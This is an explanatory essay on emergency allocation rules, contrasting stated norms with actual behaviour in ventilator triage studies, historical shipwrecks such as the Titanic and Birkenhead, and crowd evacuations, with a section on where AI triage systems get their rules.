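# Emergency allocation rules for AI: what studies of disaster behaviour show about stated norms and actual practice

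## Rules for who is saved first, and how to tell whether they are followed

An emergency allocation rule determines who gets a scarce life-saving resource first, such as a seat in a lifeboat, a bed in intensive care, an ambulance, or the attention of the only rescuer on the scene. Bioethicists and lawyers argue about which rules are fair. Economists, psychologists and sociologists study what people do in a shortage, which may not match those rules. Both lines of work now bear on artificial intelligence, because software that ranks patients or steers a crowd follows some rule about who goes first, whether or not anyone chose it.

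Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. The first is a 68-year-old man who arrived at nine in the morning. He will die within an hour without the ventilator and has a 70% chance of surviving with it. If he survives, he could expect to live another 12 years. The second is a 28-year-old nurse who arrived at ten. She can wait until evening and has a 50% chance of surviving on the ventilator. If she survives, she could expect to live another 50 years.

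Triage is the sorting of patients or casualties by urgency or expected benefit to decide the order of care. The staff here have to triage two people, and an allocation rule would determine whom they should pick. Such a rule is a stated norm if it appears in a law, a protocol, an order or a widely voiced expectation. Actual practice is what the staff then do, which outsiders know only through whatever records, video, interviews or survival figures remain.

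Stated rules and actual practice can differ even without a disaster. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes organ waiting lists in the United States that were supposedly first come, first served, while doctors quietly kept ill or old people off them. Other lists favoured the sickest, and some transplant centres misrepresented how sick their patients were.

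### The principles, applied to one ventilator

Persad and colleagues sort eight principles by the value behind each: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. They also reject the idea that doctors can avoid choosing between these values by relying on "medical need". Medical knowledge can provide the 70% and the 50%, but it can't settle how much weight a year of life should carry against a life.

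Equal treatment could mean a **lottery**, which is quick and hard to corrupt. It would give the man and the nurse even odds, even though one stands to gain 40 years and the other four months. **First come, first served** gives the ventilator to the man, who arrived an hour earlier. The American Thoracic Society has defended this rule as a natural lottery, but Persad and colleagues think it doesn't even treat people equally, because people with money, connections and good information reach the front of queues sooner.

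Favouring the **worst-off** usually means treating the sickest first, as emergency rooms do, and that again means the man. If a second ventilator comes free in the afternoon, the rule saves both patients. If none does, the staff have used their only machine on whoever was closest to death that morning, which Persad and colleagues consider a morally arbitrary reason. They prefer to count the person who has lived the fewest years as worst-off. Under **youngest first**, the nurse then gets the ventilator, but applied strictly the rule would also put a two-month-old ahead of her, which they think is wrong.

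The two benefit-maximising principles conflict here. To save the **most lives**, the staff should treat the man, because his chance of survival is 0.7 and the nurse's is 0.5. To save the **most life-years**, they should treat the nurse, because the expected gain is 25 years (0.5 × 50), compared with 8.4 (0.7 × 12) for the man.

**Priority to those who help others** also favours the nurse, either because she might return to work and save other people (instrumental value) or because the hospital might owe her something for risks she has already taken (reciprocity). The first reason is weaker than it seems, because someone ill enough to need a ventilator may not recover in time to help anybody. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this objection from a Canadian protocol.

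Seafaring has the opposite tradition, **helpers last**. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) describes a maritime convention under which the captain and crew must conduct a safe evacuation, and crew who follow procedure leave after the passengers. Applied to the hospital, this rule would put the man first, but it fits poorly because a nurse lying in a bed is no longer in charge of anyone's rescue.

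"Women and children first", the norm that women and children board lifeboats before men, only partly fits this scheme, which has a principle for saving the youngest first but none for favouring women. Persad and colleagues think that favouring the young has an appeal that favouring women lacks, because everyone ages, so a rule that treats ages differently can still treat people equally over their whole lives.

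Their own proposal, the complete lives system, gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, can use a lottery to settle near-ties, and gives helpers priority only in public health emergencies. It would presumably send the ventilator to the nurse. They answer the charge of ageism by noting that everyone who is 65 was once 25. That answer is strongest when a rule stays in force for a lifetime. If the rule is first applied in a pandemic, a man of 68 never had its protection when he was young.

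### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) call what most people do the descriptive norm and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. They argued that each influences behaviour separately, and that people act on whichever norm they are attending to at the time.

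The experimenters tested this in a hospital garage, which they had either cleaned or strewn with litter. Visitors returning to their cars found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. In half the cases a confederate dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the floor. In the other half the confederate simply walked past. When the confederate walked past, 14% of visitors littered in the clean garage and 32% in the dirty one. When the confederate littered, the figures were 6% and 54%. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the widening of the gap was. If visitors had simply imitated the confederate, both figures would have risen.

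A garage is a very different setting from a sinking ship, and no one could run the experiment with lives at stake. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen at a blocked exit, where the people at the back might copy those in front, whether they are queuing or shoving.

A stated norm is an injunctive norm that somebody has put into words. Actual practice is the behaviour from which onlookers learn a descriptive norm. We therefore can't tell from practice alone what people believe they ought to do. For example, over half the visitors in one condition of that experiment dropped their handbills, even though their society strongly disapproves of littering.

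### Five kinds of evidence

**Survival records** show who lived and who died, so researchers have to infer how people behaved. Elinder and Erixson studied 18 maritime disasters from 1852 to 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. They reasoned that men, being stronger on average, should survive more often if everyone tries to save themselves. Higher survival among women is therefore evidence that men gave way, and much lower survival is evidence that they did not. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that slightly lower survival among women is ambiguous, because the norm of saving women first may have failed or may have narrowed a larger gap.

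Captains' orders are even harder to infer from such data. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *Is the “Women and Children First” Norm a Myth?* (2012), objected that the study counted a ship as having a "women and children first" order whether or not anyone enforced it. It counted the *Arctic* as having the order, though no women or children on board survived. The study would also miss a crew that put women first without an order. Carpenter added that 18 wrecks are a small sample for a regression, and not a random one.

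Survivor counts can mislead if they ignore who was aboard. If a ship carries 90 men and 10 women, and 20 men and all the women survive, men outnumber women two to one in the lifeboats even though the norm of saving women first held perfectly. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* examines this base-rate problem using the *Titanic*, where most of the people aboard were adult and male, and finds that measuring how far the crew carried out the policy is surprisingly difficult.

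**Survivor interviews** give more direct evidence of what people did and why, but if someone died because they let others go first, that is known only if a witness reports it. The survivors who agree to be interviewed may not be typical either. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves?*, interviewed 21 survivors of emergencies that included sinkings, fires and stadium disasters. They acknowledge that other volunteers might have given different accounts, and that some interviewees were recalling events from years before.

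Survivors may also have played down their own selfishness. One of the 21 admitted to a selfish act against another survivor, while about six said others had acted selfishly towards them. Drury and colleagues reply that survivors seemed modest about helping too, since 81% described others helping others and only about half described giving help themselves. They also found much the same pattern in answers about queuing and calm, where there is less to be ashamed of. This is a fair defence against the suspicion that people were trying to make themselves look good, but a weaker one against the possibility that survivors share a flattering memory of the whole crowd. The researchers concede that interviews are better at recovering what people perceived than what happened.

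Shipman, a researcher at Imperial College London, notes that almost all findings of cooperation in emergencies come from interview reports. The weakness of this method therefore affects almost all of the evidence for cooperation.

**Video** avoids the problem of memory. Philpot and Levine (2022), in *Evacuation Behavior in a Subway Train Emergency*, could document the first action of each of 40 passengers after a small explosion in their carriage, which interviews could not have reconstructed. But the available footage is not a representative sample of emergencies. Van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, analysed 126 public videos of evacuations and could time people's reactions properly in only 78, because the other recordings began after the incident had started. Visitors, evacuees, bystanders or vloggers had shot 83% of the clips.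 The researchers report someone absorbed in filming in 56% of the videos, but that figure is unlikely to hold for emergencies in general, because most of the sample exists only because someone there was filming. Video also doesn't show motive, since a man who lets others pass may be generous, frozen or waiting for his wife.

**Hospital records** are large, dated and detailed, but incomplete. Walsh and colleagues had to fill in 522 of 24,138 patient-days of ventilator use in one New York health system because staff had apparently left gaps of a day or two. Missing test results are a more serious problem. Many ventilator protocols rank patients by the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 24 points for failure in six organ systems. Researchers commonly enter a missing component as normal, which makes an untested patient look healthy. In Walsh, Zhu and colleagues' *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator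 Allocation Guideline* (2023), 30.7% of the patients in the top priority group at intubation lacked three or more components. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the bottom group.

Both datasets also have a larger, less obvious gap, because they include only patients who received a ventilator. If doctors under pressure had decided not to offer someone a ventilator, that person would be missing from the data, so the data would not show the rationing.

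**Simulations** run a protocol on past patients by computer. The 2023 study applied New York's guideline to 674 people who were on ventilators during the worst weeks of spring 2020, repeating the run 10,000 times because the guideline breaks ties at random. On average, 164 patients per run lost a ventilator or never got one. In reality, all of them had received one and 44.4% had survived, compared with 34.8% of the patients who would have received the machines instead. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .06), but if it is real, the guideline would have moved ventilators towards people less likely to live.

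In their simulations, Walsh and colleagues assumed that everyone who lost a ventilator would die, though their 2026 work added runs in which 10% or 30% of the real-life survivors lived anyway. More importantly, simulated doctors always follow the rule, so the results don't show whether tired staff would take a ventilator from a patient who was using it. Simulation is good for comparing rules on the same people. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* covers 40,439 past admissions. One guideline put 9% of them in its lowest priority group and the other put 4%, but only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both.

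### Where a machine gets its rule

In an emergency, AI can rank patients for treatment or a bed and decide which caller gets the nearest ambulance. It can also guide evacuees through signs, phones or loudspeakers, and search for casualties and sort them, for instance from a drone. Allocation is most obvious when AI ranks patients, but a drone that searches the east wing of a building first also gives people there priority over those in the west wing.

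Engineers can take the rule for such a system from a written protocol and turn it into code. The rule is then a stated norm that outsiders can read and object to. Coggins and Steinert (2023) are wary of this approach in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, which is about social robots such as receptionists. They argue that a panel of experts will build in the habits of its own group and paternalistically impose its idea of what is good for others. Letting users vote doesn't solve this, because a 51% majority can impose its choice on the other 49%.

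The worry about bias also applies to triage, but the charge of paternalism applies less well. Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, and when two patients need one ventilator, they can't each choose for themselves, so somebody has to decide between them. Persad and colleagues set a better test for any allocation system, which is that the public can understand, discuss and revise it.

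**Records of past decisions** are another source. Developers train a model to predict the recorded answer in each case, so it learns what people actually did, including their lapses. Software trained on who got onto those organ waiting lists could learn to exclude old people, even though the official rule was first come, first served. Coggins and Steinert add the problem of pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each believes that the others support it. Their example is college students who drank heavily to fit in with classmates, many of whom also disliked it. A machine that learned from the students' behaviour would copy the drinking without detecting that they disliked it. The argument is conceptual and they tested no system, but it follows from the difference between descriptive and injunctive norms, since a record of behaviour shows what people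 do and not what they approve of.

The remaining source is **text about emergencies**. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, can recommend one of the two patients from a description of them. Its training text can include protocols and ethics papers alongside news reports, memoirs and disaster fiction, so it mixes what people should do with what they did. Some of that text is also unrepresentative. Writers have covered the *Titanic* more than almost any other disaster, but it was an exception among shipwrecks. About half of the survivors whom Drury and colleagues interviewed spoke of "mass panic", but every one of them also described people helping. The researchers concluded that the phrase was a ready-made explanation from popular culture, and a language model's training text includes a great deal of popular culture.

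Designers can combine all three. A hospital might code a protocol, tune its cut-offs on old admissions and use a language model to summarise the doctors' notes it takes as input. If that system passes over the man of 68, it may be hard to tell which source was responsible.

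## Who survives shipwrecks

The two best-known allocation rules at sea are "women and children first", a custom often called the unwritten law of the sea, and "captain and crew last", which is both a custom and a legal duty.

### Where the norms came from

The custom of putting women first goes back to HMS *Birkenhead*, a British troopship that struck a rock off South Africa in the early hours of 26 February 1852. Elinder and Erixson (2012) retell survivors' accounts in *Every man for himself*, the working paper behind their published study of 18 wrecks. The sea flooded the lower decks and drowned about 100 soldiers in their berths. Only three lifeboats were usable. Lieutenant-Colonel Seton, who commanded the troops, ordered his men to stand fast so that they wouldn't swamp the boats, and one survivor remembered him drawing his sword to keep the way clear. The ship sank about 20 minutes after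 it struck. All seven women and 13 children escaped, but only a third of the men survived.

The men gave up fewer seats than the legend suggests. About 85 people got away in boats, and the women and children needed only 20 of those places. On the only passenger list available, 53 of 64 crew members survived (83%), compared with 28% of everyone else. That list omits many crew members whom nobody could identify, so the crew's true survival rate is lower if most of them drowned. The phrase "women and children first" spread widely only after the *Titanic* sank, 60 years later.

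The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea sets out the crew's duty in an evacuation. *Surviving the Titanic Disaster* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2009) adds that crew members should abandon ship only after helping to save the passengers, so a captain who boards the last boat has fulfilled the duty.

An American court had to decide how the duty applied in a lifeboat. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, the *William Brown* hit an iceberg in 1841, 250 miles from land. The captain, the whole crew and about half the passengers got into two boats, and the other 31 passengers went down with the ship. The larger boat was leaking and overloaded, and the crew threw about a dozen passengers, but no sailors, overboard. The mate had told them to spare women and not to separate husbands from wives.

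In *United States v. Holmes*, a jury convicted Alexander Holmes, the only one of these sailors the authorities could find, of manslaughter. Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that sailors must be sacrificed before passengers, except for those needed to keep the boat afloat and under control. He said the fair way to choose among people with an equal claim was to draw lots. An English court was stricter in 1884, when it tried two starving sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food. It held that necessity is no defence to murder, so drawing lots would not have protected them.

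### The Titanic

The *Titanic* left port with 2,207 people and lifeboat places for 1,178. This was more than the law required, because British rules from 1894 based the number of boats on a ship's tonnage rather than the number of people aboard. The water was about 2°C, so anyone without a place in a boat was almost certain to die.

The captain of the Titanic ordered women and children first, and about 70% of them survived, compared with 20% of the men. In Elinder and Erixson's data, 356 of the 486 women aboard survived, as did 356 of the 1,722 men.

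Survival also varied by class, from 62% of passengers in first class to 42% in second and 25% in third. Frey and colleagues point out that the lifeboats were close to the first-class cabins, whose occupants heard of the danger sooner and knew the senior officers. Most people in third class did not know where the boats were, and nobody had held a safety drill for them.

The crew's survival rate was lower than the passengers' (24% against 38%), but this doesn't show that they did their duty, because nearly all of them were men and only 17% of adult male passengers survived. When Elinder and Erixson compare people of the same sex, the crew's deficit of 14.2 percentage points becomes an advantage of 3.5, which falls just short of statistical significance. When they also allow for age and class, the crew's survival rate is 14.1 points higher than that of comparable third-class passengers.

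First Officer Murdoch ran the loading of the Titanic's lifeboats on the starboard side, and Second Officer Lightoller ran it on the port side. In a widely repeated account, Lightoller took the order to mean women and children only and kept men out of boats that had room, while Murdoch let men board when no women were waiting. If so, a man's chances depended on which side of the deck he was on. The survival data are not enough to test this account, because they include each person's sex, age and class but not the side of the ship they left from.

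The difference between the two readings would matter because the boats saved about 650 people and more than 500 places went unused. Frey and colleagues attribute the empty places to passengers who were reluctant to leave an apparently safe ship and to a panicking deck crew who launched the early boats partly empty. A strict "women and children only" rule would have left even more places empty, since it excludes men even when no woman would lose a place.

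The same economists also model the decision to help. A person starts with a chance of survival F, and each unit of help, h, reduces that chance by a fraction γ of F, leaving F(1 − γh). The other person gains n(1 − e^(−qh)), where n is the strength of society's helping norm and q determines how quickly extra help loses its value. The helper weights that gain by r, the closeness of the two people, so helping is worthwhile only if r × n × q is greater than γ × F. The model therefore predicts that people will help more when the norm is strong, when the other person is close to them, or when their own chances are already poor. Survival records don't reveal n or r, so the model explains how a norm could work but doesn't measure how strong it was.

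### Does a norm need time?

*Behavior under Extreme Conditions* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2011) describes the *Titanic* disaster as a quasi-natural experiment, because an outside event suddenly put everyone aboard in mortal danger. The obvious comparison is the *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed in May 1915. The two ships carried similar numbers of people and lost similar shares of them, but the *Titanic* took two hours and 40 minutes to sink, while the *Lusitania* took 18 minutes (Smithsonian Magazine, *Titanic vs. Lusitania*).

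Women had no survival advantage on the *Lusitania*. Torgler told Science News that time was the key factor. On this view, people act selfishly when an emergency leaves them only minutes, and follow social norms if the danger lasts long enough.

The *Lusitania* is weak evidence of selfishness, though. Elinder and Erixson found that 37% of women and 40% of men survived, a difference small enough to be chance. Survival varied more by age, at 44% for people aged 16 to 50, 32% for children and 28% for older people. The two disasters also differed in much more than how fast the ships sank. The *Lusitania* had more than enough lifeboats, but it listed heavily and kept moving, which made them hard to launch. Its captain ordered women and children first, but Elinder and Erixson found no sign that anyone enforced the order. Two ships are too few to separate the effect of time from the effects of these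 other differences.

### Eighteen wrecks

Elinder and Erixson tested the idea on a larger set of disasters. They set aside the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, whose stories had suggested most of the hypotheses, and based their main results on the other 16 ships. The table shows the share of each group that survived, based on the counts in the working paper.

| Ship | Year | Order to put women first | Women | Men | Passengers | Crew |
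|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Birkenhead* | 1852 | Yes | 100% | 34% | 28% | 83% |
| *Arctic* | 1854 | Yes | 0% | 20% | 11% | 21% |
| *Golden Gate* | 1862 | No | 36% | 50% | 38% | 66% |
| *Northfleet* | 1873 | Yes | 4% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| *Atlantic* | 1873 | No | 0% | 52% | 33% | 91% |
| *Princess Alice* | 1878 | No | 12% | 22% | 16% | 33% |
| *Norge* | 1904 | No | 10% | 29% | 19% | 34% |
| *Titanic* | 1912 | Yes | 73% | 21% | 38% | 24% |
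| *Empress of Ireland* | 1914 | No | 11% | 40% | 21% | 59% |
| *Lusitania* | 1915 | Yes | 37% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| *Principessa Mafalda* | 1927 | No | 73% | 74% | 70% | 87% |
| *Vestris* | 1928 | No | 24% | 65% | 41% | 70% |
| *Morro Castle* | 1934 | No | 75% | 77% | 71% | 83% |
| *Princess Victoria* | 1953 | No | 0% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| *Admiral Nakhimov* | 1986 | No | 64% | 69% | 60% | 82% |
| *Estonia* | 1994 | No | 5% | 22% | 12% | 20% |
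| *Princess of the Stars* | 2008 | Not known | 2% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| *Bulgaria* | 2011 | Not known | 27% | 60% | 34% | 75% |

Women had a clear survival advantage over men on only two of the 18 ships, the *Birkenhead* and the *Titanic*. They had a clear disadvantage on 11, and the difference on the other five could be due to chance.

To combine the ships, Elinder and Erixson use a linear probability model. It scores survival as 1 and death as 0, and in its simplest form it is:

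survival = ship effect + b × female

The variable "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The ship effect accounts for everything that people on the same ship had in common, such as the weather or the severity of the damage, so b compares only women and men on the same ship. The estimate of b is −0.167, so women were 16.7 percentage points less likely to survive than men on the same ship.

The article expresses this as survival rates of 17.9% for women and 34.6% for men, so women survived at about half the men's rate. The gap is a fair average, but the rates themselves are misleading because they are the model's fitted values for its baseline ship. The arithmetic matches the *Birkenhead*, where every woman actually survived. Across all 16 ships, 1,009 of 3,790 women (26.6%) and 3,178 of 7,188 men (44.2%) survived, which puts the women's rate at about three-fifths of the men's.

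How long a ship took to sink made no detectable difference to women's relative survival. Elinder and Erixson call a ship quick if it sank in under 30 minutes, with the cut-off adjusted for the number of people aboard. Women's relative survival was 0.5 points better on quick ships in a separate test and 3.2 points better in the joint test, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In the working paper, quick sinkings do look worse for women when the *Titanic* is included, so the support for Torgler's conjecture comes largely from the *Titanic*, the ship that inspired it. The *Birkenhead* also fits his view poorly, since its soldiers held back even though the ship sank in 20 minutes.

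### The effect of the captain's order

The joint test lets the gap between women and men depend on several features of the wreck at once. Its reference case is a slow sinking, no later than the First World War, of a ship that wasn't British, on a voyage of no more than a day, with women making up at least 36.8% of the passengers and no order to put them first. There, women trail men by 17.9 points. Other features change the gap as follows:

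- **The captain orders women and children first:** women gain 9.6 points.
- **The wreck happens after the First World War:** they gain 7.3.
- **The ship sinks quickly:** they gain 3.2.
- **The voyage has lasted more than a day:** they gain 2.6.
- **Women are a smaller share of the passengers:** they lose 5.0.
- **The ship is British:** they lose 10.1.

An order on the reference ship cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 8.3. If that ship is also British, the gap rises to 18.4, which is hard to reconcile with British men's reputation for gallantry at sea. After the war, the gap on the same British ship would be 11.1.

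Elinder and Erixson conclude that women get priority because of the captain's policy rather than the men's moral sentiments. They compare the captain's order to an economic game in which a third player can pay to punish anyone who refuses to share, so selfish players share to avoid punishment. Enforcing the order also requires a sacrifice from the captain, who has to stay aboard until the women and children are off. Without an order, the situation is closer to a game in which one player decides how much to give away and only shame limits selfishness.

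This account is plausible, but the evidence for the 9.6-point estimate is weak. Only three ships in the main sample had the order, and when Elinder and Erixson test its effect without the other features, the estimate falls to 1.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. The calculation also treats nearly 11,000 people as independent observations, although the order varies only by ship, so it overstates the precision.

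The three ships are the *Birkenhead*, the *Arctic* and the *Northfleet*. The *Birkenhead* had only seven women aboard, so the result depends mostly on the other two, where three of 139 women survived. These ships still count as evidence that the order helped because the model predicts that women would have done even worse without it. For a ship like the *Northfleet* without the order, it predicts that women's survival rate would be 30.4 percentage points below men's. But only 26.6% of the men survived, so the gap couldn't have exceeded 26.6 points. The actual gap was 22.7 points, so the model attributes to the order an improvement over an impossible outcome.

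The evidence that captains can make men give way comes mainly from the *Titanic*. In the working paper's version of the joint test, the effect of the captain's order is about 7 points in the main sample, 15 with the *Lusitania* added and 31 with the *Titanic* added instead.

The outcome of each order is more informative than the average. According to Elinder and Erixson, Seton drew his sword on the *Birkenhead*, and officers on the *Titanic* reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. The captain of the *Arctic* threatened violence but hesitated to use it, and crew members filled the boats. On the *Northfleet*, men rushed the boats even though the captain threatened them and one man was shot in the leg. The captain's wife left in the first boat and was one of only two adult women to survive. Force therefore didn't guarantee obedience. The soldiers on the *Birkenhead* were already under military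 discipline, and the *Titanic*'s officers started loading while most passengers still felt safe. These conditions may have mattered as much as the threats.

The list of ships with a "women and children first" order is itself uncertain. According to the working paper's account of the *Norge*, the captain told people to give women and children priority, apparently without enforcing it, but the paper's table records no order for the ship. Women on the *Norge* survived at a third of the men's rate.

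### Captains and crew

Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers of the same sex in the main sample. When Elinder and Erixson analyse each ship separately, they find a clear crew advantage on nine of the 18 and no clear difference on the rest. A "crew last" rule would produce the opposite pattern if the crew followed it and doing so lowered their chances of survival.

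Some crews deserted their passengers. The first lifeboat to leave the *Principessa Mafalda* reportedly held 42 people, 40 of them crew, and did not return for anyone else after reaching the rescue ships. On the burning *Morro Castle*, some of the crew left in lifeboats before the evacuation began.

The *Empress of Ireland* had one of the largest crew advantages, with 59% of the crew surviving compared with 21% of passengers, but for reasons other than desertion. Its captain saw that a collision was unavoidable and called all hands, so the crew were awake and on deck while the passengers slept. The ship sank in 14 minutes. The official inquiry found no selfishness or cowardice among the crew. Crews also know the way out and have often trained for emergencies, and some of them have to be in the lifeboats to handle them, as Baldwin's rule allowed. The 18.7-point crew advantage combines the effects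 of all these factors with those of desertion, and the data can't separate them.

Nine of the 16 captains in the main sample died with their ships. The other seven didn't necessarily break the rule, since at least four of them seem to have stayed as long as they could. The captain of the *Arctic* stayed aboard until it sank and spent two days on a piece of debris before a ship found him. The captain of the *Atlantic* remained on the wreck until everyone still alive had been taken off. The captain of the *Empress of Ireland* was thrown from the bridge when the ship capsized, and the acting captain of the *Morro Castle* was among the last survivors to leave.

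### Was it every man for himself?

Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in these disasters. Their figures show that men rarely gave way to women consistently enough for women to survive more often, but women can have lower survival rates even when no man pushes ahead of them.

None of the 235 women on the *Atlantic* survived, while 52% of the men did. The single women slept in the stern and the families amidships, and both areas flooded almost at once, according to Elinder and Erixson. The single men slept in the bow, which stayed dry longer. By one estimate, no woman travelling alone in steerage reached the boat deck, so the men there had almost no women to let go first.

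In two other wrecks, putting women in the boats may have killed them. The crew of the *Vestris* loaded women and children into separate boats from the men, apparently without an explicit order from the captain. One boat sank when it reached the water, and two were still hanging from the ship when it went down. All 12 children died, and only eight of the 33 women passengers survived. On the *Princess Victoria*, a boat carrying mostly women and children smashed against the hull, and no woman or child survived. In a table of survival rates, both ships look like failures of the norm. Carpenter's objection about crews who put women first without an order applies to both.

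These three ships explain only part of the pattern. Without them, the gap between men's and women's overall survival rates in the main sample narrows from 17.6 percentage points to 14.2.

Strength probably explains some of the remaining gap between men's and women's survival. Most of the *Northfleet*'s survivors seem to have lived because they could climb the rigging and hold on. The *Princess Alice* sank in the Thames within four minutes, at a time when few people could swim and women's clothing was heavier and more restrictive than men's. The *Estonia* tilted so far that moving through its corridors became nearly impossible, and only about 300 of the 989 people aboard reached the boat deck. The survival rate was 4% for those over 50 and 20% for those aged 16 to 50. A disaster that is so much deadlier for older people is likely to be deadlier for women too, however the men behave. The gap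 has narrowed since the First World War, which fits this explanation, because more women have learned to swim and their clothes have become easier to move in.

A boarding order also matters only if people have to queue for the boats. After the *Titanic*, an international conference agreed that passenger ships must carry lifeboat places for everyone aboard, which should have made who goes first much less important. Later ships often had enough boats but couldn't launch them. The *Empress of Ireland* had lifeboat places for 1,948 people and 1,448 people aboard, but the crew launched only nine of its 64 boats. The *Estonia*'s crew launched three of its ten lifeboats. In wrecks like these, people lacked time and ways to reach the deck, and "women and children first" offers little guidance about either.

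The choice of ships probably also makes people look worse. Elinder and Erixson started from an almanac's list of notable wrecks, which they think overrepresents Western and widely reported disasters. They had to leave out some of the deadliest, including the Philippine ferry *Doña Paz*, for lack of reliable passenger lists. They also excluded any wreck in which fewer than 5% of the people died. This removes the most successful evacuations, where orderly behaviour is most likely to have helped. Including the *Birkenhead* has the opposite effect, because they added it for its fame as an example of chivalry.

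Survival rates can contradict witnesses' accounts of how people behaved. Witnesses to the sinking of the *Principessa Mafalda* described looting, fights and a crew who took the first boat for themselves, but the sea was warm and calm, other ships were close by, and women survived at almost the same rate as men. Every woman aboard the *Princess Victoria* died when it sank in a severe winter storm, although witnesses described passengers and crew helping one another to the deck and into the boats.

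## How people treat one another in evacuations

Elinder and Erixson concluded that people in shipwrecks mostly look after themselves, and planners have long expected the same of crowds on land. This expectation is usually called "mass panic". According to the theory, a frightened crowd exaggerates the danger, fear spreads through it like an infection, and instinct overrides social rules, so people trample one another to reach the exit.

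In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the US military paid university teams to find out how civilians would behave under the stress of a disaster. Officials assumed that people would panic, turn on one another or freeze, according to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster* (Van Brown and Vollman, 2026). But early researchers such as the sociologists Charles Fritz and Enrico Quarantelli mostly found that survivors adapted and helped one another, and most later research has found the same.

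Much of that help came after the danger had passed, though. *Theorizing disaster communitas* (Matthewman and Uekusa, 2021) describes how cafés gave away meals after a munitions ship exploded in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917, and how the city received over 1,000 offers to adopt orphans. Giving away a meal is much easier than letting a stranger leave a burning building first, so the best test of the panic theory is how people behave while they are escaping.

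### Why strangers help

Researchers who reject the panic theory disagree about why people cooperate. Some attribute this to ties and habits that existed before the emergency. On this view, people keep to their everyday roles, so they queue and make way for the elderly. They also stay close to family and friends, sometimes at the risk of death. One version, the affiliation model, predicts that people will panic if they are among strangers in an unfamiliar place.

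Drury, Cocking and Reicher think that facing the same danger can lead people to see themselves as one group and help one another, even if they have never met. For *Everyone for themselves*, they interviewed 21 survivors of 11 events, which ranged from sinkings and stadium disasters to an overcrowded beach party. The interviewers first asked what people had done, and then whether they had felt united with the crowd. The researchers classed 12 interviewees as identifying strongly with the crowd and nine as identifying weakly. Feeling close only to one's own friends did not count as strong identification.

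| What the interviewee reported | Strong identification (12 people) | Weak identification (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A shared sense of danger | 11 | 6 |
| Survivors helping others | 10 | 7 |
| Receiving help | 8 | 4 |
| Giving help | 8 | 3 |
| People following everyday rules | 8 | 3 |
| Others being selfish towards someone else | 4 | 4 |
| Others being selfish towards the interviewee | 4 | 2 |

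Most of the help went to strangers, which counts against the affiliation model. One survivor of the 1989 crush at Hillsborough, a football ground in Sheffield, said of rival fans, "People stopped being supporters of a football team and were just people." Some fans used advertising hoardings as stretchers.

The comparison between the two groups is less convincing because both are so small. A gap this large in giving help would arise by chance about one time in five. The cause could also run the other way, since people have good reason to feel united with a crowd after a stranger pulls them out of a crush.

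The University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)* describes four experiments in which participants escaped from an animated underground station. They could stop to help injured characters, but doing so delayed their own exit. A short text described each participant as either a member of a group or an individual in a crowd.

In the first experiment, with 72 people, the text largely failed to make participants feel like group members, but those who did feel that way helped more. A second experiment, with 40 people, found the same correlation. In the third, with 62 people, those cast as group members helped more, but the difference was not significant. Only the fourth, a student project with 40 people that used football supporters as the group, found that the assigned identity significantly increased helping. None of the experiments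 found a pattern in pushing, perhaps because the on-screen instructions explained how to push and made it seem like part of a game. Shared identity may well cause people to help, but the experimental evidence is weak.

The same researchers studied the London bombings of 7 July 2005 while memories were fresher, gathering 141 newspaper accounts, more detailed secondary accounts from over 30 eyewitnesses, 14 emails and 12 interviews. From this material and earlier disasters, they concluded that solidarity within a crowd can improve its chances of survival. They advised emergency services to work with the crowd instead of excluding it, and their findings were included in NATO guidelines, according to the University of Sussex. Although the newspaper accounts are the most numerous source, they should carry less weight than their number would imply because reporters choose striking stories.

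### The World Trade Center

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 provides a much larger sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, choosing them at random from lists of people with badges for the two towers. Random selection avoids the problem of relying on volunteers, but the sample still excludes people who died.

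About 17,400 people were in the towers when the first plane hit, and roughly 2,150 of them died. In the north tower, the plane destroyed all three stairwells in the impact zone, and nobody above the 91st floor escaped. Of the roughly 7,500 people on the floors below, an estimated 107 died.

The survivors were slow to leave. The median delay in the north tower was three minutes for people up to the 76th floor and five minutes for those just below the impact. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, 2005) reports that before leaving, 70% of survivors from that tower talked to others, 46% gathered their belongings, 30% helped others, and 3% carried on working. People who saw smoke or damage tended to look for more information first, which delayed them further. The panic theory predicts instead that people will exaggerate the threat and rush for the exit.

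In the 2001 evacuation of the World Trade Center, about two-thirds of survivors from the north tower said that support from others had helped them get out, and 73% said that crowded stairwells had held them back. At least two people in the south tower climbed towards the impact zone to help others and never got out. Later that day, local mariners carried between 350,000 and 500,000 people away from Lower Manhattan by boat, according to *The Association between Socioeconomic Status and Race/Ethnicity with Home Evacuation*.

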